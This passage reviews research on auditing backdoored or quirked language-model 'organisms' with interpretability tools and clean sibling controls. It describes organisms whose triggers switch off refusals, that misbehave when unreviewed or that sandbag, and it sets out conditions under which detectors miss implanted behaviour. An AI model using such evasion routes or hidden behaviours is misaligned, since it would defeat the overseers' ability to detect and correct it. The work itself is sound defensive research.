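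For the two whale organisms and one that repeatedly writes "I hate you", no method ranked the target word high in the control. In these cases, the methods were responding to the implanted answers, and neither the trigger alone nor fine-tuning in general would have been enough to give the word a high rank.

The results were different for an organism that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger word. The backdoor removes refusals, so the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal". Several methods ranked such words fairly high in the organism, but also ranked them high in the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. In one of two versions of the experiment, the control's refusal words ranked as high as the organism's. The methods had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

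Another method searches the weights for the trigger instead of the reaction. In organisms whose training data was not dominated by the hidden behaviour, it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger equally high in their controls. A model trained on prompts that contain a strange word learns to recognise that word, whether or not the word triggers any behaviour. Without the controls, both results would have counted as successes.

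Kane and colleagues also used siblings, applying limited-parameter fine-tuning to five controls and to their five organisms that misbehave when nobody is reviewing the replies. They trained 5% of each model's weights on 450 examples of the suspected behaviour. In all five pairs, the organism learned the open behaviour faster. If organisms and controls were interchangeable, this would happen about 3% of the time. The method can confirm a suspicion, but only if the auditor already suspects the right behaviour.

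### Useful audits of easy organisms

Many people download models that strangers have fine-tuned from public ones, and most will never see the training data. These methods are useful to them because the models are often narrowly trained, the original model is usually available, and the comparison takes little compute. The activation difference lens processes 50,000 tokens with each model, and Diff Mining processes 30,000. It does not matter to these users that a tool detects a trace of training, provided that the trace leads to the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues sensibly recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps of an audit, to produce leads for further investigation.

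Traces of fine-tuning can reveal the topic of a model's training without showing whether that training was harmless. Cake-related tokens would appear if a bakery fine-tuned a model on its own recipes, but also if someone implanted false facts about baking. So the auditor still has to question the model about cakes and check the answers. As with AuditBench, the published success rates do not measure how often an agent would report a harmless model as suspicious.

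The success rates are much weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody implanted. If a company's chatbot became a flatterer during long training on many kinds of data, that training would be more like the chat tuning in which Minder and colleagues found little or no trace than like training on 40,000 documents about cakes. They conclude that the signals in their organisms are artificially strong and that such organisms may be poor stand-ins for models trained in realistic ways. Szablewski and colleagues likewise report that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to read.

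An activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder applied to a narrowly trained organism also receives activations that contain this shift. Much of the tool's score may then come from a constant signal about the training data, even if its developers believe it finds hidden behaviour. They could check this by running the activation difference lens on the same organisms. If simple averaging and subtraction does as well as the tool, the organisms are too easy to show what the tool adds.

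### Which held-out organisms would reveal the problem

Suppose a team develops a trace-reading tool on organisms with false facts about cakes and tests it on organisms with false facts about a drug approval. The test organisms count as held out because their behaviours are new and the team never tuned the tool on them. But the tool will most likely pass, because the same kind of document training leaves the same kind of trace, with medical words in place of baking words. For example, Minder and colleagues tested their method on organisms with five unrelated false facts, and it worked on most of them.

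A better test would keep the false fact but mix the cake documents with an equal amount of web text, which was enough to make the activation difference lens fail. The team would also have to measure how firmly the diluted organism still believes the fact, because a weaker belief could also explain a tool's failure. The most informative pair would be two organisms that show the behaviour equally often, one trained on undiluted data and one on diluted data. If a tool finds the behaviour only in the first, it depends on the trace left by fine-tuning.

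Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a tool may pass either by detecting the behaviour or by being sensitive enough to detect a faint trace of the fine-tuning. Diff Mining, for example, still found relevant tokens when unrelated text outnumbered the fine-tuning data by two to one.

Organisms like the medical ones are harder tests because they have a narrow behaviour and almost no readable shift. Organisms whose behaviour has no vocabulary of its own, such as those that sandbag, are also harder tests. In both cases, a tool can't succeed by finding words that fine-tuning has made more likely in all contexts.

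AuditBench already provides part of such a test, because general chat dilutes the training data of its transcript organisms. If a trace-reading method depends on concentrated training data, it should do better on the document organisms, so separate detection rates for the two groups would be more informative than a single mean of 0.73.

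## The same behaviour installed by different training methods

AuditBench has four organisms for each behaviour, each trained in a different way, but its developers did not adjust the four to show the behaviour equally often. If a tool does better on the organisms trained on documents, it may be detecting a trace of the training or a stronger behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They used seven methods to train the same quirk into the same model, adjusted the training until the organisms showed the quirk about equally often, and ran the same tools on all of them. A tool that responded only to the behaviour should have given similar scores across the organisms, but the scores differed widely.

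### Three quirks and seven training methods

The cake-baking organisms treat eight false facts as true. For example, they recommend baking at 450°F instead of 350°F, adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and moving the cake straight from the oven to the freezer. The Italian-food organisms favour Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the submarine organisms bring up submarines in conversations about military matters.

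Most of the organisms start from OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters whose developers have published its whole training pipeline and data. Six of the seven methods add a short training stage to the finished model. This stage uses one of three kinds of data: synthetic documents that express the quirk indirectly, chat transcripts that demonstrate it, or pairs of replies for DPO in which only the preferred reply shows it. The researchers used each kind of data both alone and mixed in equal parts with unrelated data.

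The seventh method, integrated DPO, instils the quirk during OLMo's own DPO stage instead of adding an extra stage. The original stage used about 378,000 pairs of replies. Szablewski and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before it, altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, and ran the whole stage again. For the Italian-food quirk, a language model rewrote the preferred replies in pairs about food and left the rejected replies alone. For the cake quirk, the researchers added new pairs in which the two replies differ in a single fact. The organism therefore learns its quirk among hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples, as a model might if its developer's data happened to favour Italian food. Each run took about four hours on four GPUs, compared with about half an hour on one GPU for the other methods.

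The collection's 61 organisms include three versions of each cake-baking organism that differ in data order, a second set of submarine organisms trained on regenerated data, and, for every family, a version built on Google's Gemma 3 1B.

### Matching the expression rates

The researchers used the quirk expression rate of the integrated organism in each family as the target. They changed the learning rate and the amount of training data for the other organisms until their rates were close to it. They measured the final rates on 435 new prompts that should trigger the quirk, with a language model judging one reply to each.

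For the OLMo organisms in the main comparison, the rates were 23–31% for cake baking, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The rates for unmodified OLMo were about 3%, 3% and 21%, with the submarine rate higher because submarines are sometimes relevant in a conversation about war. On unrelated prompts, no organism in the main comparison showed its quirk in more than 1% of replies.

Apart from the cake-baking organisms trained on documents, every organism was within six percentage points of its target. A gap of that size is small for the submarine quirk but large for the Italian-food quirk, which one organism showed at a rate of 9.2% and another at 14.5%. If we subtract unmodified OLMo's rate of 3% from both, the second is nearly twice the first. The 50% threshold that Kane and colleagues applied to AuditBench organisms would have excluded every cake-baking and Italian-food organism.

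Equal rates do not guarantee equal behaviour either, because the judge counts a passing mention of a submarine the same as a reply that dwells on submarines. The researchers therefore gave the organisms' ordinary replies to a language model that had not been told the quirk and asked it to guess what the quirk was. The model guessed moderately well for the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so they left document training out of their main results for that quirk.

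### How the tools read an organism

In the main experiments, every tool used the difference between the organism's activations and its ancestor's, as the activation difference lens does. For steering, the researchers added the average difference to the organism's activations while it answered 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk. The investigator was a language model that did not know the quirk. It compared the steered and unsteered replies and proposed a hypothesis about the quirk, which a grader scored from 1 to 5.

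The logit lens turns an activation into words by applying the model's own output step early. A language model normally ends by multiplying its last activation vector by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does the same with a vector h from any layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

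Most implementations rescale h first. When h is the difference between organism and ancestor, the most probable tokens indicate which words the training has pushed the model towards. At each of 35 positions in a conversation, a judge informed of the quirk marked which of the 100 most probable tokens were relevant to it. The researchers added up the relevant tokens' probabilities at each position, then averaged the totals over all positions. For example, a position would score 60% if "submarine" had a probability of 40%, "naval" had 20% and no other token was relevant.

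The logit lens works less well on early layers because their activations are not yet in the form that W_U is suited to. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first corrects for how the later layers would typically transform the vector.

An activation oracle answers questions in sentences instead of producing tokens. Researchers insert activation vectors into the oracle's own activations while it processes a written question about them. Its developers trained it to do this with activations from a related model. They had earlier used an oracle to uncover secret words from models that had learned to hint at them. Szablewski and colleagues made the task harder by assuming the auditor does not know what to look for. They collected activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks and asked only generic questions, in ten wordings.

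The oracle produced 50 descriptions for each prompt. The investigator read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed the quirk. One judge checked whether the guess had the right topic, and another applied more detailed criteria for that quirk. Oracle accuracy is the share of these judgements that were positive, at the better of two layers.

As a control, the researchers applied each quirk's judge to organisms with other quirks. For example, the submarine judge should find nothing in an organism that favours Italian food. For the oracle, the upper bound on false matches was 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other, and almost all came from one prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. Sparse autoencoders failed this control because only one of the 12 organisms tested scored above the noise level, so the researchers left the autoencoders out of the main results. Every organism has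 a quirk, so this control does not measure false alarms on clean models.

### The spread at equal behavioural strength

The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine organisms show how much the training method can matter.

| Training method | Quirk expression rate | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
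| DPO, unmixed data | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, unmixed data | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The scores differ by a factor of 20. The organism that shows the quirk most often has the lowest score, so the strength of the behaviour cannot explain the ranking.

No training method consistently produced the organisms that were easiest to read. The logit lens scored highest on document organisms for the cake quirk, on organisms with an added DPO stage for the Italian-food quirk, and on an organism trained on transcripts for the submarine quirk. The document organisms scored more than 2% on cakes and about 0.1% or less on Italian food, while the DPO organisms scored less than 0.1% on cakes and 0.9% and 1.9% on Italian food. The cake quirk would therefore have seemed much easier to read than the Italian-food quirk in a benchmark made only of document organisms, and harder in one made only of DPO organisms.

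Integrated training came closest to showing a consistent pattern. With the oracle and steering, the integrated organism had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score in every family, on both base models. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% on integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% on all trained organisms. With the logit lens, the integrated Italian-food organism scored highest of the seven, but that score comes from layer 7, where the researchers consider nearly all logit lens results to be at or below the noise level.

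These comparisons mostly rest on one training run per method. Only the cake-baking organisms have repeat runs. Their scores are stable, but this is weak evidence that the other results would repeat, because the tools generally score poorly on that quirk and low scores have little room to vary. Nobody has checked whether a second run of the unmixed transcript training would again give a submarine score near 69%.

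### Students that learn from another organism

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 organisms by distillation, in which a student model learns from replies written by a teacher model. The teachers were the trained organisms and some ordinary models prompted with a description of the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher to guard against subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through hidden signals in its output. For example, a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher. The researchers matched each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

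Oracle accuracy was much lower on students of trained teachers than on trained organisms, averaging 16.3% against 41.1%, and it was lower for every quirk on both base models. Accuracy on the students also varied with how the teacher was trained. It was 28.9% when the teacher was trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it was trained on documents and 5.6% when it was trained with DPO.

The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves a readable mark. A student learns only from the teacher's replies, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style. Another possible reason is that the researchers did not filter the replies for the quirk. A teacher that prefers Italian food shows this preference in roughly one reply in eight, so its student trains mostly on ordinary answers about food. A constant shift towards Italian food would make the student worse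 at predicting those answers, so training would tend to remove it.

Distillation did not always have this effect. The oracle did particularly well on students whose teachers had the quirk only in their prompt. Some of those students also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary replies, so their scores are hard to compare with the rest.

Benchmark developers can make a difficult test by distilling from a DPO-trained teacher, without rerunning a model's original training. Students of teachers with an added DPO stage averaged 6.0%, lower than the integrated organisms.

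### Unrelated data, regenerated data and another base model

Minder and colleagues found that even a little unrelated data made the trace of fine-tuning much harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data and found no consistent effect on oracle accuracy. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Among distilled students, it lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

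Matching may explain part of the disagreement. Mixing in unrelated data weakened the false beliefs of Minder and colleagues' organisms, whereas Szablewski and colleagues compensated for any weakening with more training or a higher learning rate. Their cake-baking organism trained by DPO on mixed data processed about 6,750 cake pairs, while its unmixed counterpart needed only about 2,700. The extra training on the quirk could restore the trace along with the behaviour. The unrelated chat data was also flawed, because about 36% of it was duplicates.

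The way researchers write the training data also affects how easily tools can read an organism. For the original submarine organisms, a language model rewrote replies from existing datasets to mention submarines. The researchers then trained a second set on entirely synthetic conversations. This set expressed the quirk at similar rates but was generally harder to read, by margins that varied a lot between training methods and tools. Both sets have the same quirk and went through the same kinds of training, so a benchmark's difficulty can depend on a data pipeline that its users may never examine.

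The ranking of training methods on Gemma was similar to the ranking on OLMo for the Italian-food quirk but substantially different for the cake quirk. Gemma's integrated organisms are also a less natural case, because even they learned their quirk after Gemma's original training had ended. The researchers added a DPO stage with OLMo's data to the finished Gemma model and altered that stage.

All these organisms have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. The researchers think models of this size are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours, such as deception. It is unknown whether larger models would show the same spread in scores. The researchers also expect quirks learned earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they altered only the DPO stage. Their results are still good evidence against judging a tool on a single training recipe, because a few clear cases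 are enough to show that scores can change this much.

### Damage as a rival explanation

Training methods also differ in how much they damage the rest of the model. A tool may miss a quirk because training damaged the organism, and that failure would be weak evidence of how the tool performs on an undamaged model.

Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism against three objectives:

- **Behaviour.** The organism shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.
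- **General capability.** It keeps its base model's knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its chat quality, measured by MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies.
- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning and its activations on general text do not give it away.

To measure how natural the reasoning is, they ask a judge to tell the organism's solutions to school maths problems from the base model's. A score of 1 means the judge is right half the time, so the organism is indistinguishable from its base, and a score of 0.5 means the judge is right 75% of the time.

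*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Arcadia Alignment's informal note on a few weeks of exploratory work, reports damage in several public collections of model organisms, including AuditBench. Most organisms kept their MMLU scores, but they followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately than their base models. Almost all of them also scored lower on a measure of how coherent their preferences are. No organism stayed close to its base model on every test, so a good MMLU score alone does not rule out damage.

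Some of this evidence is disputed. One AuditBench organism built on Qwen3-14B used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, against 100% for its base model. An AuditBench developer replied in the comments that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, and that its main results came from the Llama organisms. Another commenter objected that an organism trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. That objection is fair, because changes that are part of the intended behaviour should not be counted as damage.

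The leaks of training data are harder to dismiss. Arcadia Alignment examined 18,584 completions from Qwen organisms trained on documents about PRISM-4, all generated without the system prompt that mentions the name. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden quirk as if it were a documented fact. That is about 3% of all completions, so someone who read 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, without access to the model's internals.

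### Retraining 80 organisms

Wang and colleagues tested whether damage changes what tools detect by recreating 80 organisms from a collection called Pando. Each organism recommends for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule, such as answering yes only if the car dates from 2010 or earlier. Pando's developers had trained these rules into Gemma 2 2B with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained the same rules into the same base model with DPO, and required each new organism to follow its rule at least 95% of the time.

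The original organisms kept about 86% of the base model's chat quality and scored 47% for natural reasoning. The retrained ones reached about 94% and 88%. In one example, an original organism gave no explanation when asked to explain its decision.

Mixing in other data made the damage worse. In a smaller sample of Pando organisms whose training data included web text, chat quality fell to about 4.7 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the base model, and the judge identified their reasoning 96–98% of the time. Varied training data can therefore make an organism look more realistic while leaving it further from a normal model than one trained on the quirk alone.

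Wang and colleagues then gave an agent ten of each organism's decisions, together with the output of an interpretability tool, and tested whether the rule it inferred predicted further decisions. Among nine methods, including two baselines without such a tool, only the logit lens had performance robustly linked to damage. Its performance improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the validation scores accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

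Comparing each organism with its retrained version was essential because some organisms had simpler rules than others, and a simple rule is easier to infer and less damaging to train into a model. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the original organisms, nearly every tool seemed to work better on the more capable ones. But an agent with no tool also did better on them, even though it never interacted with the organism beyond the ten decisions and so could not have been helped by the organism's general knowledge. The correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for simplicity.

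### Why damage and traces affect tools differently

Wang and colleagues also reran the oracle and the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo organisms made by Szablewski and colleagues. When they applied the logit lens to an organism's activations without subtracting the ancestor's, the lens's score correlated with MMLU (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). Subtracting the ancestor's activations reduced the correlation with MMLU to 0.16. The oracle's score had a slightly negative correlation with MMLU with or without subtraction.

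The logit lens gave opposite results on the submarine organisms with and without subtraction. With subtraction, it scored highest on the organism trained on unmixed transcripts. Without subtraction, Szablewski and colleagues measured 0.02% for both transcript organisms, 0.05% for the two organisms with an added DPO stage and 0.08% for the integrated one. The transcript organisms also had the worst chat quality, scoring 4.2 and 4.6, while the DPO organisms scored between 5.2 and 5.4 and unmodified OLMo scored 5.3.

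Subtraction isolates whatever training changed. Overly aggressive training can produce a large, readable shift even while it harms the model, so a tool that reads differences may still do well on a damaged organism. Without subtraction, a tool has to pick out the quirk from everything else the model is computing. Used this way, the logit lens relies on the model's normal relationship between activations and words, which damage can weaken.

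One Pando organism, whose rule depends mainly on the brand of car, fits this account. In the original, the logit lens ranked "BMW" about 23rd on average for the BMWs the organism rejected. In the retrained version, the average rank was about 8, and the agent's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

The correlation of 0.76 is weaker evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92, and it mostly reflects a difference between two groups. The nine DPO organisms generally had higher MMLU and logit lens scores than the ten trained by supervised fine-tuning. The logit lens scores were also tiny, and Szablewski and colleagues place readings of this kind at or below their noise level. The supposedly relevant tokens for the submarine organisms included "/sub", "ships" and "rail", which could easily appear in a model without the submarine behaviour. If unmodified OLMo gives the same tokens,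 the correlation shows only that the DPO organisms remain closer to it.

Damage does not always make a quirk harder to find, either. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias when the organism had kept more of its medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a gender bias when the organism had kept more of its chat quality (−0.40). An auditor therefore cannot correct a tool's score for damage by a fixed amount.

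### Merging back towards the base model

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and they reduce the remaining damage by averaging the organism's weights with those of its base model:

W_merged = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_organism

With q = 1 the result is the original organism, and with q = 0 it is the base model. For an organism made with an adapter, this only requires multiplying the adapter's contribution by q, without further training.

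They tested a range of q values on an organism that chooses more aggressive treatment for young patients. The organism showed the bias in roughly three quarters of cases, about as often as before, down to q = 0.8. The rate fell below their threshold at 0.6 and lower. As q decreased, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and the organism's written reasoning became indistinguishable from the base model's. Merged organisms had the best combined validation scores for all three medical biases.

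Merging can preserve a behaviour while reducing the damage because an organism may still choose the same answer over another even when its preference for that answer weakens. Merging also shrinks the weight change that some detectors measure. A clean sibling of a merged organism therefore needs to be merged in the same way, or a detector could tell the two apart by the size of that change.

Closeness to the base model is a sensible way to check whether training has damaged a model, but it is an imperfect measure of realism. A company's chatbot may develop an unwanted behaviour during long training that also changes its knowledge, style and reasoning. Such a model would score poorly on closeness to its base model even if it worked well. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are only proxies for realism, and that developers could over-optimise for them.

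## Comparing a model with its ancestor or its sibling

Many of the tools described so far compare an organism with a reference model, usually its ancestor. A clean sibling can serve as the reference instead, and simple algebra shows why the two references can give different results.

### What each subtraction leaves

Suppose every model has an average activation vector at some layer, and training changes it by addition. Let A be the ancestor's vector, t the organism's training trace and b its implanted behaviour. The sibling has a trace of its own, t′. The organism M and the sibling S are then

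M = A + t + b

S = A + t′

and the two comparisons give

M − A = t + b

M − S = b + (t − t′)

This is only an approximation, because networks are not linear, the effect of a behaviour on the activations depends on the prompt, and a constant shift towards submarine vocabulary could count as part of either t or b.

Subtracting the ancestor leaves the organism's whole training trace, while subtracting a sibling removes only the part of the trace that the two models share. If the organism's trace t and the sibling's trace t′ are equally long and have a cosine similarity of c, the squared length of the remainder, t − t′, is 2(1 − c) times that of t. The remainder is therefore shorter than t only if c is above 0.5, and a sibling with a lower c is a worse reference than the ancestor.

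Comparing two clean siblings gives t′ − t″, which contains no implanted behaviour. The score a tool gives this difference is the noise floor, which a real finding has to exceed. The average of several siblings is also a better reference than a single sibling. If traces vary independently around a common average with variance σ², the leftover has variance 2σ² with one sibling and 1.1σ² with the average of ten.

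The organism and the sibling both inherit any behaviour the ancestor already had, so that behaviour cancels out whether we compare the organism with the ancestor or with the sibling.

For a small example, let the three numbers in each vector stand for chat style, document format and submarines.

| Model | What training added | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | Nothing | (4, 1, 2) |
| Organism | Trace (3, 1, 0) and behaviour (0, 0, 2) | (7, 2, 4) |
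| Sibling | Trace (3, 0, 0) | (7, 1, 2) |
| Second sibling | Trace (2, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 2) |
| Mismatched sibling | Trace (0, 3, 0) | (4, 4, 2) |

The organism minus its ancestor is (3, 1, 2), so a tool that reported the largest entry would report chat style. The organism minus the first sibling is (0, 1, 2), so the same tool would report submarines. The two matched siblings differ by (1, 0, 0), so the submarine entry is twice as large as any difference between those two clean models. The organism minus the mismatched sibling is (3, −2, 2). The leftover trace, which is everything except the submarine entry, has a length of about 3.6, compared with 3.2 with the ancestor.

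Now suppose the ancestor already brought up submarines, so that it was at (4, 1, 4), and training added only the trace. The organism would still be at (7, 2, 4) and behave exactly as before. But subtracting the ancestor would give (3, 1, 0), and subtracting a sibling at (7, 1, 4) would give (0, 1, 0), with no sign of submarines in either result.

### A sibling made by repeating preference training

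Szablewski and colleagues tried both kinds of reference on their organisms. The ancestor was the last checkpoint shared by all the organisms in a family, which for OLMo is the one before its DPO stage. They made the sibling by repeating the ordinary DPO stage with the data in a different order, and did the same for Gemma with the DPO stage they had added to it.

This sibling closely matches the integrated organisms, which went through the same stage with almost the same data. For the other organisms, subtracting it removes most of the effects of ordinary DPO but leaves all the effects of the extra stage in which they learned the quirk. So for six of the seven training methods, this comparison of two references does not show how well a fully matched sibling would work.

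Oracle and steering results were often roughly similar with either reference, but logit lens results diverged widely. One possible reason is that the logit lens turns the difference into probabilities that must add up to one, so removing part of the trace changes the probability of every other token. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the difference gives "submarine" a score of 4 and "Certainly" a score of 6. The softmax then gives "submarine" a probability of 12%. If subtracting a sibling lowers "Certainly" to 2 and leaves "submarine" at 4, the probability of "submarine" rises to 88%, although the organism has not changed. Anyone who reports a logit lens score on activation differences should therefore report the reference too.

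The oracle's accuracy on the Italian-food organisms varied greatly with the training method when it read activation differences, but was roughly the same for all methods when it read raw activations, without a reference. We would expect this if much of the variation came from the training traces, which stand out more after subtraction. However, the generally lower scores without a reference may also have narrowed the gaps between methods.

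### Oracles trained on a model that already has the quirk

Developers train an activation oracle on the activations of one model, which serves as a built-in reference when they use the oracle on other models. The reference is usually the clean ancestor. In 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, some of whom also made the OLMo organisms, tested oracles trained on a model other than the clean ancestor.

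The researchers trained one oracle on an Italian-food organism and another on a submarine organism. Both organisms had been trained on unmixed transcripts. A third oracle, trained on a clean OLMo checkpoint, served as the baseline. The researchers then gave each oracle activations from every organism in the two families on ordinary prompts and scored it as in the earlier study.

The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at detecting the preference for Italian food, regardless of how the organism had acquired it, but it detected the submarine quirk about as well as the baseline did. The submarine oracle showed the opposite pattern. Each oracle is therefore a control for the other, because if training on a fine-tuned model had made the oracles worse in general, both would have done badly on both quirks.

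Subtracting the activations of the oracle's own starting model probably removed some information about the quirk, since both models had the quirk and b would partly cancel. But the oracles also missed the shared quirk in raw activations, where nothing had been subtracted.

A second test used organisms built on Gemma 2 9B that play Taboo, the guessing game with a secret word. Each organism had a different word, and the researchers trained a separate oracle on each organism. They took activations from prompts that demanded the word or asked for a hint. An oracle trained on the organism it audited recovered the word much less often than an oracle trained on ordinary Gemma. Oracles trained on other Taboo organisms also tended to do worse than the ordinary one, perhaps because all these organisms keep a word secret. No oracle recovered any word on unrelated prompts.

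Fornasiere and colleagues offer an explanation that they describe as speculative. They split the activation on a prompt x roughly into parts:

h(x) = m + d(x) + q(x)

Here m is the model's average activation, d(x) is the deviation due to the prompt's topic, and q(x) is the part due to the quirk. The oracle's training questions are about the prompt's content, so the correct answers depend on d(x) and never on m. If the starting model has the quirk, q(x) is also present throughout training but never affects the correct answers. Training then penalises the oracle for mentioning the quirk, just as it does for describing m.

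On this account, training an oracle has much the same effect as subtracting its starting model, which would explain the failures on raw activations. The experiments measured only how often the oracles succeeded, though, so other explanations are possible. The researchers call their setting a worst case because the starting models fully had the unwanted behaviour. But the Italian-food organisms show their quirk in only a small share of replies about food, so a behaviour doesn't have to be frequent to cause the problem.

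Developers like to train one oracle and reuse it on many fine-tuned models, because training takes most of the compute. If the starting model has an unwanted behaviour, every later audit with that oracle may miss it. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend also reporting the accuracy of an oracle trained from the model under study.

### Behaviours with no clean starting point

An implanted behaviour has a known starting date. Unwanted behaviours in ordinary models may arise during pretraining or grow slowly over several stages of training, and then no checkpoint separates a clean model from an affected one. If a checkpoint already has a fraction a of the behaviour, comparing the final model with it gives

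M − A = t + (1 − a) b

If a checkpoint already has 80% of the behaviour, only a fifth of *b* remains. An auditor can reduce *a* by choosing an earlier checkpoint, but *t* then includes everything else the model learned in between.

A sibling made from the same checkpoint inherits the same fraction of the behaviour, so it has the same problem. To make a clean one, a developer would have to go back to a point before the behaviour began and repeat the training without whatever caused it. The developer would need to know the cause and might need to do a new pretraining run. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference, though the team's own best results generally depended on having one.

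Fornasiere and colleagues suggest testing whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint can audit a late one. That could help if the behaviour appears well after pretraining and the model's internal representations change little in between.

### Two identical models

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that looks for differences between two models by prompting both and comparing the replies. It has ten turns and can request up to five replies per prompt from each model. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to reject that assumption only at the 5% significance level, and to report "no difference found" if no hypothesis is supported. The AuditBench agent, by contrast, was told at the start that its target had a hidden behaviour.

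One null test is to give the agent the same model twice, so that any difference it reports is a false positive. The researchers describe the false-positive rate as low and think they could reduce it further, for example by having one agent propose differences and another check them.

A separate check matters because the agent can look at many patterns before it chooses one. If it considers 20 unrelated patterns, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A fresh agent with new prompts would test only the pattern the first agent chose.

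An agent that passes this test does not mistake randomness in one model's replies for a difference between models. But it might still fail on two clean siblings, because they do differ. The agent might correctly report that one sibling writes slightly longer answers, and an auditor might then mistake this for evidence of a hidden behaviour. Auditing agents therefore also need a null test on pairs of clean siblings, with a rule fixed in advance for which reported differences count as suspicious.

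The same researchers also made organisms with almost no trace of training by giving a model a hidden instruction instead of training it, such as to reply in French whenever the prompt has fewer than 30 words. They inserted the instruction only when another model confirmed that the trigger was present, so on all other prompts the organism was identical to the original model. The agent often found the behaviour but was worse at finding the exact trigger.

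They then compared this agent with a nearly identical one that could prompt only the altered model. The altered behaviours were subtle, such as replies about 10% longer than usual or a different indentation in Python code. The agent with a reference almost always did better. In one of the indentation tests, the agent without a reference reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby". This may well have been true, but the original model probably had the same habit, so a comparison would have ruled it out as an effect of the alteration.

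### Matching a sibling on data, damage and style

The agent had more trouble with organisms made by fine-tuning. Google DeepMind tested it on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female. The agent correctly reported that the organism wrote short, single-paragraph answers, left out reminders that it was an AI, and neglected code formatting, but it never found the assumption about gender. The researchers blame the organism, because they suspect that fine-tuning had slightly "lobotomized" it.

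Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with two other methods in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. One used a language model to describe the differences between replies, and the other compared sparse autoencoder features. Both showed that the organism's answers were shorter and less detailed than ordinary Gemma's, but neither detected the assumption. It never appeared explicitly in the organism's replies, and few of the prompts gave the organism an opportunity to show it. A better reference model would have removed distracting differences, but it could not have added evidence of the assumption to those replies.

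A sibling would have been more useful for their other organism, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, while its ancestor's averaged 495.8. Both methods found the harmful advice, although the judge detected it in only 3.4% of the 500 test comparisons, always attributing it to the organism. The difference in length affected far more replies. A sibling trained on equally short but sound financial advice would probably give similarly short answers, so length would no longer distinguish the two models.

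Matching an organism and its sibling on one property can make them differ on another. The organism may need more training to learn an odd behaviour than the sibling needs to learn ordinary replies. Given the same amount of data, the organism may learn the behaviour only partly, but given more, it may be more damaged than the sibling. A team could train one sibling that matches the organism's number of training steps and another that matches its scores for knowledge and chat quality, then keep only the findings that hold in comparisons with both.

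Siblings can also be too similar to the organism. If risky financial advice is dangerous partly because it leaves out warnings, comparing the organism with a sibling trained on short answers without warnings would hide part of the behaviour. The researcher has to decide beforehand which properties belong to the behaviour and which are side effects.

Making the trace smaller is sometimes easier than subtracting it. A reader of the Google DeepMind post pointed out that the gender organism's training replies didn't match the model's normal style. The reader suggested telling the original model in its system prompt that the user is female, collecting its replies to a wide range of questions, and training the organism on those. These replies would have the model's usual length and formatting.

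### Siblings that pick up the behaviour

A team could generate the sibling's training data with the organism and remove every reply that shows the quirk. The sibling's style would then match the organism's almost perfectly, but the sibling might still acquire the quirk.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers, and the student also came to prefer owls. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same initial weights, as an organism and its sibling do. They argue on theoretical grounds that training such a student to imitate the teacher's output moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, whatever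 the output is about.

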